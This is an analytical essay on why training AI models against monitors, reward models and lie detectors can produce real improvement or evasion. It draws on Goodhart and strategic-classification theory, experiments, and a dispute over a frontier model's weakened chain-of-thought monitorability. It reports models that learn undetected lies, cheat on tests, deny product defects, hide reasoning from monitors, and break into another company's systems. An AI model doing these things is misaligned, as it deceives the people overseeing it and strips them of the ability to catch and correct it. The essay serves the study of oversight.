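In causal failure, the developer's own intervention breaks the link. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that the windmills change the wind.

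Adversarial failure requires another agent with goals of its own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Of these, only adversarial failure needs an agent that responds. A monitor that gets worse under training pressure is therefore weak evidence that the model is working against it, even if the pressure does serious harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how often it differs from the goal by a very large amount. If such gaps are common enough, more pressure can go beyond failing to improve the true result and make it worse, even when no agent reacts.

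What counts as adversarial failure is unclear. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, objects that the category is too broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of regressional and extremal failure are statistical. Evasion that a model learns purely out of habit, for example, is hard to classify. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term only for models that actively manipulate the measure. According to the paper, its models were too weak for this effect to be expected in its experiments, and its results might not hold for more capable models.

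### Changing features at a cost

A strategic arm decides only how much of its payoff to pass on, whereas people in strategic classification can change how they appear to whoever judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to select students, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads.

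In one model, a school publishes a rule, and each family then decides whether to change its features. Acceptance is worth 1 to a family and rejection −1, so a family makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. The school and the families both know the costs.

Suppose 100 books cost 1 unit, and the school would do best to accept children from homes with more than 150 books if nobody reacted to its rule. If the school announces this rule, even families with no books will find it worth buying enough to qualify, and the school accepts everyone. If it instead requires 350 books, only families that already own more than 150 will buy the rest. The school then accepts exactly the children it wanted, although some of their families have bought up to 200 useless books.

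A developer could similarly make a monitor stricter than seems right for untrained models, expecting training to make all outputs look better. Hardt and colleagues prove that a school can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples if the cost of a change is the value of the new state minus the value of the old one, as with books. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. Their method also did better than a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right.

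In this model, every decision is judged by the features people had at the start, so no change counts as an improvement. Even a child who read the new books would not count as a better student. The purpose of alignment training is to change the AI's behaviour, so the theory needs a way to represent honest effort.

### When honest effort pays

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models when pressure produces improvement and when it produces evasion. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, which raise various measures at different rates. The evaluator sees only the measures and rewards the agent according to some rule.

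Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for its results on a hidden set of tests and for a reviewer's rating. A unit of honest effort adds 1 to each measure. A unit of effort spent on making poor work look impressive adds 3 to the rating and nothing to the test results. If the reward gives the tests a weight of w<sub>1</sub> and the rating a weight of w<sub>2</sub>, honest effort is at least as profitable as faking when

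$$w_1 + w_2 \ge 3w_2, \quad \text{that is, when } w_1 \ge 2w_2$$

When both weights are 1, honest effort earns 2 per unit and faking earns 3. When the weights are 3 and 1, honest effort earns 4 and faking still earns 3.

The developer could also avoid the problem by ignoring the rating, because the test results in this example cannot be faked. Combining measures matters more when an agent can fake each of them. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both an exam score and a homework score, while a unit spent cheating adds 3 to the exam score and a unit spent copying adds 3 to the homework score. If the teacher counts only one of the scores, faking it raises the grade more than studying does. If the teacher adds the two scores together, studying raises the total by 4 per unit of effort, and cheating or copying raises it by 3.

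In general, if honest effort adds a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> to the two measures, and separate ways of faking them add b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub>, some rule can make honest effort the best choice exactly when

$$\frac{a_1}{b_1} + \frac{a_2}{b_2} \ge 1$$

The left side is the amount of faking that would produce the same scores as one unit of honest effort. In the classroom example it is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, so faking both scores takes more effort than studying. If it were below 1, a student could fake the same scores with effort left over. No rule that rewards higher scores, even one that requires a pass in both, could then make studying the best choice.

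Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule of this kind works, a weighted sum of the measures also works. The amount of effort available can affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

Two monitors that are each easy to evade may therefore be effective together if evading one doesn't help evade the other. If a single kind of faking added 3 to both classroom scores, 2/3 of a unit of faking would replace a whole unit of studying, and combining the scores wouldn't help.

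It is less clear what corresponds to effort in a language model. Limits on reasoning length or the amount of training might force a model to trade off honest work against faking, as a student with one free evening must. But a model might also learn both to do good work and to exaggerate it, and the weights would then affect how much it does of each.

### The same measure under different rewards

Suppose the coding model can also spend effort on working faster, which adds 1 per unit to a measure of speed and nothing to the other measures. The table shows what a unit of effort earns when the rating has a weight of 1 and the other weights vary.

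| Weight of tests | Weight of speed | Honest effort earns | Faking earns | Speed earns | Response to the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Cooperative |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Neutral |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Adversarial |

The reviewer and the weight of the rating are the same in every row. In the cooperative case the rating rises because the work improves, whereas in the adversarial case it rises without any improvement in the work. In the neutral case the model puts all its effort into speed, so the rating does not affect its behaviour.

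Models can therefore respond to the same method in different ways in different training runs, so a decay curve measured under one reward may be wrong under another. In a bandit algorithm, each arm may need to be a method combined with the rest of the reward, giving the developer many more arms to try.

### Why the difference is causal

Data on existing models are not enough to tell a developer how effort affects each measure, as Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) explain in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They consider a company that hires programmers and notices that the skilled ones contribute more to open-source projects. The company could see the same data whether contributing makes people more skilled or skilled people simply like to contribute. Rewarding contributions will improve the applicants in the first case, but in the second it will produce contributions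 and no extra skill.

They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\text{quality after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[\text{quality before}]$$

If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say it encourages gaming.

Miller and colleagues' main theorem concerns a procedure that takes data and the cost of each change, then either finds a rule that produces improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Under a mild assumption, anyone with such a procedure could use it to discover which way causation runs between every pair of directly linked variables. Observation alone can't generally reveal this, so designing good incentives requires some causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues point out that experiments can supply that knowledge, so the task is still possible. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*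 (2020) studies a decision-maker that learns which features matter by watching how people respond to its rules.

Miller and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that it is safe to reward only measures that cause good behaviour, and never those that merely result from it. In their example, practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the rule rewards only the score. People can also raise the score directly, and how hard this is depends on how much they practise. If practising makes it easier, they do more of both and become more skilled, but if practising makes it harder, they practise less and their skill falls.

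Suppose models whose reasoning mentions checking their work also write more reliable code. Rewarding these mentions will help if writing about a check leads the model to carry one out, but may not if the mentions are only a by-product of checks the model already makes. Comparing the code of otherwise identical models trained with and without this reward would show which is the case.

### Refitting a detector to the behaviour it causes

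Developers can also update a detector as the model changes, instead of designing the right reward in advance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this kind of process in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it affects what it predicts, as when a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a detector's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when the developer uses those settings. The developer repeatedly fits the detector to the cases its last version produced:

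$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the detector's error on a case z. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settings converge to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

ε limits how much the cases shift when the settings change by a given amount. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and a larger γ means the best settings move less when the cases shift. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the settings or the cases change. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this is 0.5, ten refits reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

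If the model responds too strongly to changes in the detector, refitting may never settle. Suppose a model has two forms of misbehaviour, A and B, and always uses the one that the detector rates as less likely. When the detector is fitted to A, the model uses only B, so the developer refits the detector to B, and the model returns to A. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind, in which the fitted value alternates between 0 and 1 forever although the best value is ½.

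The condition on the loss is also hard to meet. A probe can meet it if its training penalises large weights, but a monitor that is a large language model generally doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee disappears if any assumption fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that retraining can quickly become unstable when the response is discontinuous. The coding model's response is discontinuous, because all its effort moves from honest work to faking when the weight of the tests falls below twice the weight of the rating.

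A developer may settle on the detector that works best on the model's current behaviour, even though training against another detector might have led to better behaviour. Suppose that when a developer trains against detector A, the model changes until A catches 30% of misbehaviour and detector B would catch 20%. When the developer trains against B instead, B catches 60% and A would catch 50%. A developer who starts with A has no reason to switch, because A catches more of the misbehaviour the model now produces. The ordinary regret of staying with A is zero, but the policy regret, which accounts for how the model would have changed under B, is 0.3 per round.

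Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settings at a stable point differ from the best settings by at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the cases. Settling is therefore a good sign when the model responds only weakly. But "best" here means most accurate, and a detector could be very accurate about a model that misbehaves half the time. Refitting also requires knowing which cases really were misbehaviour. If these labels come from a measure that the model has learned to satisfy, the detector can settle while missing most of what it should catch.

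### Unknown costs and new options

These theories mostly assume that the evaluator knows how much effort each action takes and that the list of actions is fixed. Neither assumption fits a developer whose models keep becoming more capable.

Small errors about costs can have large effects. If books cost half as much as the school believed, every family could afford 350 of them, and the stricter rule would accept everyone. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, there is some population on which a rule that would have been perfect does no better than chance. That population is a worst case, chosen to exploit the error. They recommend choosing the rule with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible costs. The resulting guarantee still holds if the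 true cost changes within that range.

A new option amounts to some change suddenly becoming easier. A developer could allow for this by including very easy changes in the range it plans for, but if every change might be easy, no rule can guarantee much.

The effect of a new option depends on how productive it is. Suppose the coding model discovers a way to fake test results that adds r to the test score per unit of effort. With a weight of 3 on the tests and 1 on the rating, honest effort remains the best choice if r is at most 4/3. If r is 1.4, the developer can restore honest effort by reducing the weight of the tests to between 2 and 2.5 times that of the rating. If r exceeds 1.5, no weights make honest effort the best choice, and the developer needs a new measure.

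Keeping the rule secret is unlikely to help for long. Hardt et al. and Kleinberg and Raghavan both warn that people can learn about a rule by observing the decisions made with it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully know the rule, but training can adapt a model to a rule even if the model has no information about it.

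New abilities can also create aspects of quality that nobody measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent whose quality of work depends on each of its tools and on how the tools work together. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs, so there may be 55 aspects of quality to check, and with 100 tools there may be 5,050. A developer who can check three aspects per tool covers 55% of them with 10 tools and 6% with 100.

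Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their general conclusion that the agent's effort becomes ever more distorted as the share covered by the evaluation falls. The model assumes that the agent partly shares the developer's priorities and is otherwise driven by the evaluation, so if the evaluation covered nothing, the agent would divide its effort exactly as the developer wanted. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start putting effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

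Capability can also make honest effort more productive. Suppose the coding model can fake test results at a rate of 2 per unit, which is so high that no weights make honest effort earn the most. The model then improves until honest effort adds 2 to each measure instead of 1. With the original weights of 3 and 1, honest effort now earns 8, faking the tests earns 6 and faking the rating earns 3. None of these theories predicts whether the returns to honest work or to faking will grow faster as models improve.

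## Experiments that train models against a measure

Theory doesn't settle how often training against a measure improves a model's behaviour and how often it leads the model to evade the measure. Experiments can show the effect in particular cases by comparing models that differ only in the kind or amount of this training.

### Overoptimising a reward model

The best-known early experiments used reward models, which are language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train another model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when answers are optimised too far against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward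 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and treated the large one's score as the true reward.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the model's answers from their starting point using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They called its square root the distance, d. True reward, counted from its starting level, closely followed these formulas:

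$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α measures how much the pressure helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Both differ between the two methods.

If α is 1 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at 2.5 when the distance is 5, falls to 2.1 at 7, and returns to zero at 10. However, distance grows slowly with the number of answers sampled. The largest test used 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can go much further. In its formula, true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice that distance for best-of-n sampling.

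Larger reward models had a smaller β. If β fell from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example, the peak true reward would double from 2.5 to 5, and it would occur at twice the distance. The size of the model being trained mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. The paper attributes the fall in true reward mainly to extremal failure, as the answers became unlike those the reward model had learned from.

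### When true reward rises and then falls

Later work shows that this pattern is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n sampling, true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

The outcome depends on the highest scores, because best-of-n sampling selects only those. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers, whose scores follow bell curves. Suppose right answers have a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Among a few answers, the one with the highest score is more likely to be right. Among very many, it is more likely to be a wrong answer with an exceptional score. The wrong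 answers catch up at roughly

$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ is the average score and σ the spread, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, this happens at about 260 answers. If the spreads differ by 0.2, it takes about 270,000. A developer might therefore see only improvement in tests and meet the decline later. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a rise and fall on school-level maths problems, and avoided the fall by scoring answers more pessimistically.

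The 2022 formulas do not include the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only slowly. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the highest true reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. K should therefore depend on the amount of data, although these experiments again used a large reward model in place of people.

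Overoptimisation also occurs with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap language model to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger model from another company both scored answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this divergence. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. When Yang and colleagues left out a random half of the criteria at each step, the fall was 16.4 points. Varying the measure therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it, as one would expect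 if the criteria shared some weaknesses.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the latest answers. The 2022 paper predicted that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the true reward at distance d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model. The gap between measured and true reward narrowed, but improvement slowed after the third round. The most reliable approach was to combine the data from all rounds and restart from the original model each time. When training instead continued from the latest model, the model never recovered from overoptimisation in the early rounds.

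### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked whether using a lie detector in training makes models honest. They created about 65,000 synthetic conversations in which a user asks about facts the model has been given. Each conversation has a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that directly contradicts those facts.

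The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the conversations and used to help label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. The high value for missed lies represents human raters who prefer the deceptive answer unless something alerts them to the deception.

Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's true positive rate (the share of lies it caught), the training algorithm (GRPO or DPO), the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, the type of reward model and the size of the trained model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and doesn't try out answers of its own.

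| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught | KL penalty | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | Default | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | Default | 93% |
| GRPO | About 68% | Strong | Close to zero |
| GRPO | About 68% | Weak | About 90% |
| DPO | 82% | Default | 15% |

Before this training, the main 8-billion-parameter model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so the same procedure could make it much more honest or much less. With GRPO, the outcome switched sharply when the detector's true positive rate was somewhere between 60% and 75%. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic rates.

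Average rewards alone can't explain where GRPO switched. If the detector catches a share q of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of

$$-q + 2(1-q) = 2 - 3q$$

This is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever q is above one third. With q at 57%, indiscriminate lying would earn 0.29. GRPO still produced a model that lied in 93% of its answers, because the model had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Honest answers earned less than these lies, so the reward did not meet the condition that honest effort must earn at least as much as faking.

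A more sensitive detector leaves fewer missed lies for the reward model to learn from. Cundy and Gleave think this accounts for part of the effect, but doubt that it explains such a large switch. A reward model that predicted the labels more precisely made evasion easier. With it, GRPO needed a detector that caught about 75% of lies, rather than about 60%, to produce honest models. The results showed no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all of them became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

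As the detector caught more lies, it also flagged more truthful answers. It flagged about 0.1% of truthful answers when it caught 68% of lies, 1% when it caught 91%, and more than 10% when it caught over 99%. In the main experiments, a careful human would review each flagged answer, so false alarms would only take up the reviewer's time. A variant that saved this labor penalized every flagged answer without review. It produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but in preliminary results deception rose again at higher detection rates, where false alarms were more common.

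Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, a strong KL penalty and a held-out detector. Some of this advice may be impractical for the most capable models, because developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning and increasingly weak KL penalties.

The comparison between training runs is good evidence that a weak detector and a weak penalty cause evasion in this setting. It doesn't show how often real training would reward lying over honesty, because the experiment was designed to give undetected lies the highest reward. The thresholds may also differ for other data. A developer could estimate the risk better by measuring how often raters prefer false answers and how many of those answers the detector misses.

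### Updating the detector during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stayed fixed throughout training with probes that the researchers updated after every change to the model. The probes supplied the only signal for better behaviour, and a separate penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

The first experiments used models that would comply with harmful requests. With fixed probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, updated probes raised a model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

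The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. These scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 at ranking dishonest answers above honest ones, compared with 0.99 for the original model. For harmfulness, they scored between 0.85 and 0.90, close to the original scores of 0.88 and 0.89. Simple probes can therefore still detect a property after a model has been trained against a probe for it.

The updates always used the same labelled examples, so the changing model could not influence the labels, which is one danger of refitting a detector. But the probes did not specify what a good answer looks like, and the models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often misread the request as harmless or produced disrupted text. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, the answers stayed coherent and relevant.

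### Restoring lost monitorability

Training can also change how useful a model's chain of thought is for monitoring. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour without stopping it. Supervising only a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning text, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026). The paper introduces two mitigations that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

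Reinforcement learning does not always reduce monitorability. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability can increase during ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the training data.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore monitorability after training had damaged it. Their method uses no monitor. Instead, it rewards reasoning that is informative about the output that follows. For each question, the model writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair is

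$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{i,i}}{(p_{i,1} + \dots + p_{i,n})/n}$$

where p<sub>i,k</sub> is the probability that the model gives to output i after chain of thought k, and L<sub>i</sub> is the length of output i. Suppose there are two chains of thought and the output is a single word. If the word has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If its probability is 0.5 after both, the reasoning carries no information about which output will follow, and the reward is 0.

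Anwar and colleagues cap this reward so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also penalise the model if a given chain of thought starts to lead to different outputs, which encourages it to keep using words with their existing meaning.

The method was tested on three kinds of damage. The first came from training a model to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its monitorability score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less on questions from other sources, including 24% on competition maths.

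The second model had learned to cheat on programming tests under pressure from a monitor. The third had learned to deny product defects to customers after training on invented documents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Defects the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

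Undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17% of all programs, and undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2% of cases with a defect. Much of this came from better behaviour, as the share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

In a test on a model that had not been deliberately damaged, a monitor that read the model's reasoning became better at predicting unsafe answers, even though the share of unsafe answers stayed about the same (21.9% before and 22.8% after). The monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 61.3% to 66.1%, so better behaviour does not entirely explain the better monitoring.

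The reward for informative reasoning is itself a measure that models are trained against. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because a monitor may fail to extract the information. It had also used this kind of reward alongside a monitor during training to prevent the loss of monitorability. The later experiments by Anwar and colleagues are stronger evidence that lost monitorability can be recovered than that it will stay recovered, since they did not test what happens when training against a monitor resumes. They also caused the loss on purpose, so their results do not show how often ordinary training would cause it.

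### Decay, adaptation and recovery

The formula for best-of-n sampling resembles rested decay if we count each payoff as the gain from a little more pressure. That gain is α − 2βd per unit of distance. In the example above, it starts at 1, falls to zero at a distance of 5, and is −1 at a distance of 10. A chooser who knew this curve would stop at 5, or sooner if another method offered a larger gain.

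But the lie-detector experiments are evidence against a fixed curve for each method. With the same detector, weakening the KL penalty was enough to turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one.

An adaptive adversary describes these experiments better, and policy regret measures what a developer loses by choosing a fixed probe when an updated one would have led to better behaviour. The worst-case theorems are too pessimistic here, because sensitive detectors, strong penalties and updated probes often worked. However, Arora's more favourable theorem assumes smooth responses, and the sharp switch under GRPO violates that assumption. When behaviour switches this sharply, good results from one detector give little assurance that a slightly weaker one would work.

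Recovery violates the decay theorems' assumption that payoffs never rise. A developer may do better to repair a method that has decayed than to abandon it, depending on how long the repair takes. In the earlier example, one method detects 90% of misbehaviour at first and 10 percentage points less after each use, while an alternative always detects 60%. If a repair restores the first method completely but uses up a whole round, three uses and a repair give a total payoff of 2.4 over four rounds. That is 0.6 per round, the same as the alternative. If the repair takes only half a round, the average rises to 0.69.

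Restarting from a saved model, another form of repair, worked better for Wolf and colleagues than further training of a model that had gone too far. The developer loses whatever else the model had learned since that version was saved. Repairing the current model keeps more of that learning but may leave some of the damage. If each repair also lasted fewer uses than the one before, the developer would eventually do better to switch to the alternative.

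## Observations of frontier models: which monitoring methods are weakening and why

Comparing successive frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, can show that monitoring is getting harder. It is much weaker evidence about why, because each model differs from its predecessor in data, design and amount of training at once. Experiments can change one of these at a time.

The UK AI Security Institute makes such comparisons when it tests frontier models before their release. In May 2026 it predicted that AI oversight would erode unless someone intervened. Taylor and colleagues reported in December that some of the properties that make monitoring possible had since weakened faster than the institute anticipated, but we can't infer from this how much more real misbehaviour monitors now miss. The institute was also unable to complete its pre-release tests of how monitorable OpenAI's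 GPT-6 Astra is on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps.

### Work that models do without writing

A monitor that reads the chain of thought can only catch reasoning that the model writes down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) therefore studied how much OpenAI's models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in it. A model that is better at either should be harder to monitor, although the researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies.

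Models could do more without written reasoning when they had lower perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the i-th word of a text with N words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Raising those probabilities to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6.

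draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also found a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pretraining and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post asks all frontier developers to publish both figures, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't prove that better prediction is itself the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have had more computing power. But no monitor scores a model during pretraining, so either explanation points to growth in capability rather than to training against a monitor.

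Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of tasks models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. The length of tasks they can complete with one has doubled every few months. If that means every six months, then over two years the length grows fourfold without a chain of thought and sixteenfold with one. Models would still need written reasoning for their hardest tasks, and a monitor could read it. But they would eventually be able to complete a harmful task of fixed difficulty without writing any reasoning.

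Astra may be well ahead of this trend. The UK institute estimated that the model could solve maths problems of about 30 minutes without a chain of thought, while *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the figure expected from its general capability at 5 to 9 minutes. At one doubling a year, the gap is about two years of progress. However, the institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

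### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information.

The tests used one monitor that read only the chain of thought, one that read only actions and outputs, and one that read everything. The chain-of-thought monitor was less effective on Astra than on earlier models, while the monitor of actions and outputs was more effective. The decline is partly because Astra writes less reasoning for a monitor to read. That can't be the whole explanation, because the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that the monitor that read everything scored significantly lower at most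 output lengths. On some tests, though, Astra was almost perfectly monitorable or about as monitorable as Sol.

OpenAI also described Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of these, 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and was caught at the same rate, or 100 times and was caught at half the rate. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that several of OpenAI's arguments for Astra's alignment depend on reading its chain of thought, which OpenAI describes in the same document as less informative than before. OpenAI's production monitor also reads actions, so its detection rate seems unlikely to have halved, but the flags alone can't rule out a smaller drop.

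The public argument began shortly before the release, when the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. Such a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next word. Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 sequential steps. A model with 100 layers needs to spread them over at least ten words. If it goes through all its layers twice per word, five words could be enough, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

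Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the reported design might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He was mainly concerned that later models could rely on this design much more, until nearly all their reasoning took place in activations. He had recently helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and the investigators had relied heavily on chains of thought. Losing them would therefore make incidents harder to reconstruct, as well as harder to prevent.

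Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the simple picture above, doubling the depth would at most halve the number of words a given calculation needs. Some critics were relieved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had feared much worse, called the change in depth minor but urged companies to go no further. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI also told reporters it had not intended the reduction in written reasoning.

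In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". This monitoring had been OpenAI's main way of checking whether alignment training worked. He hoped that better training methods, or monitors that also read activations, could reverse some of the loss.

Pachocki and Greenblatt had signed the 2025 joint warning by Korbak and colleagues that chain-of-thought monitoring was useful but fragile. The paper recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report the results, which OpenAI did for Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice turns this recommendation into a filing to the AI Office. The signatories mostly agreed that monitorability was worth protecting but disagreed about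 how much Astra's design had reduced it, and outsiders had too little information about the model to settle that.

### Control over the chain of thought

Astra is also much better than its predecessors at controlling its chain of thought, which means following instructions about how to write it. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model without this ability would have difficulty hiding anything in its reasoning, but having the ability doesn't show that a model will do so.

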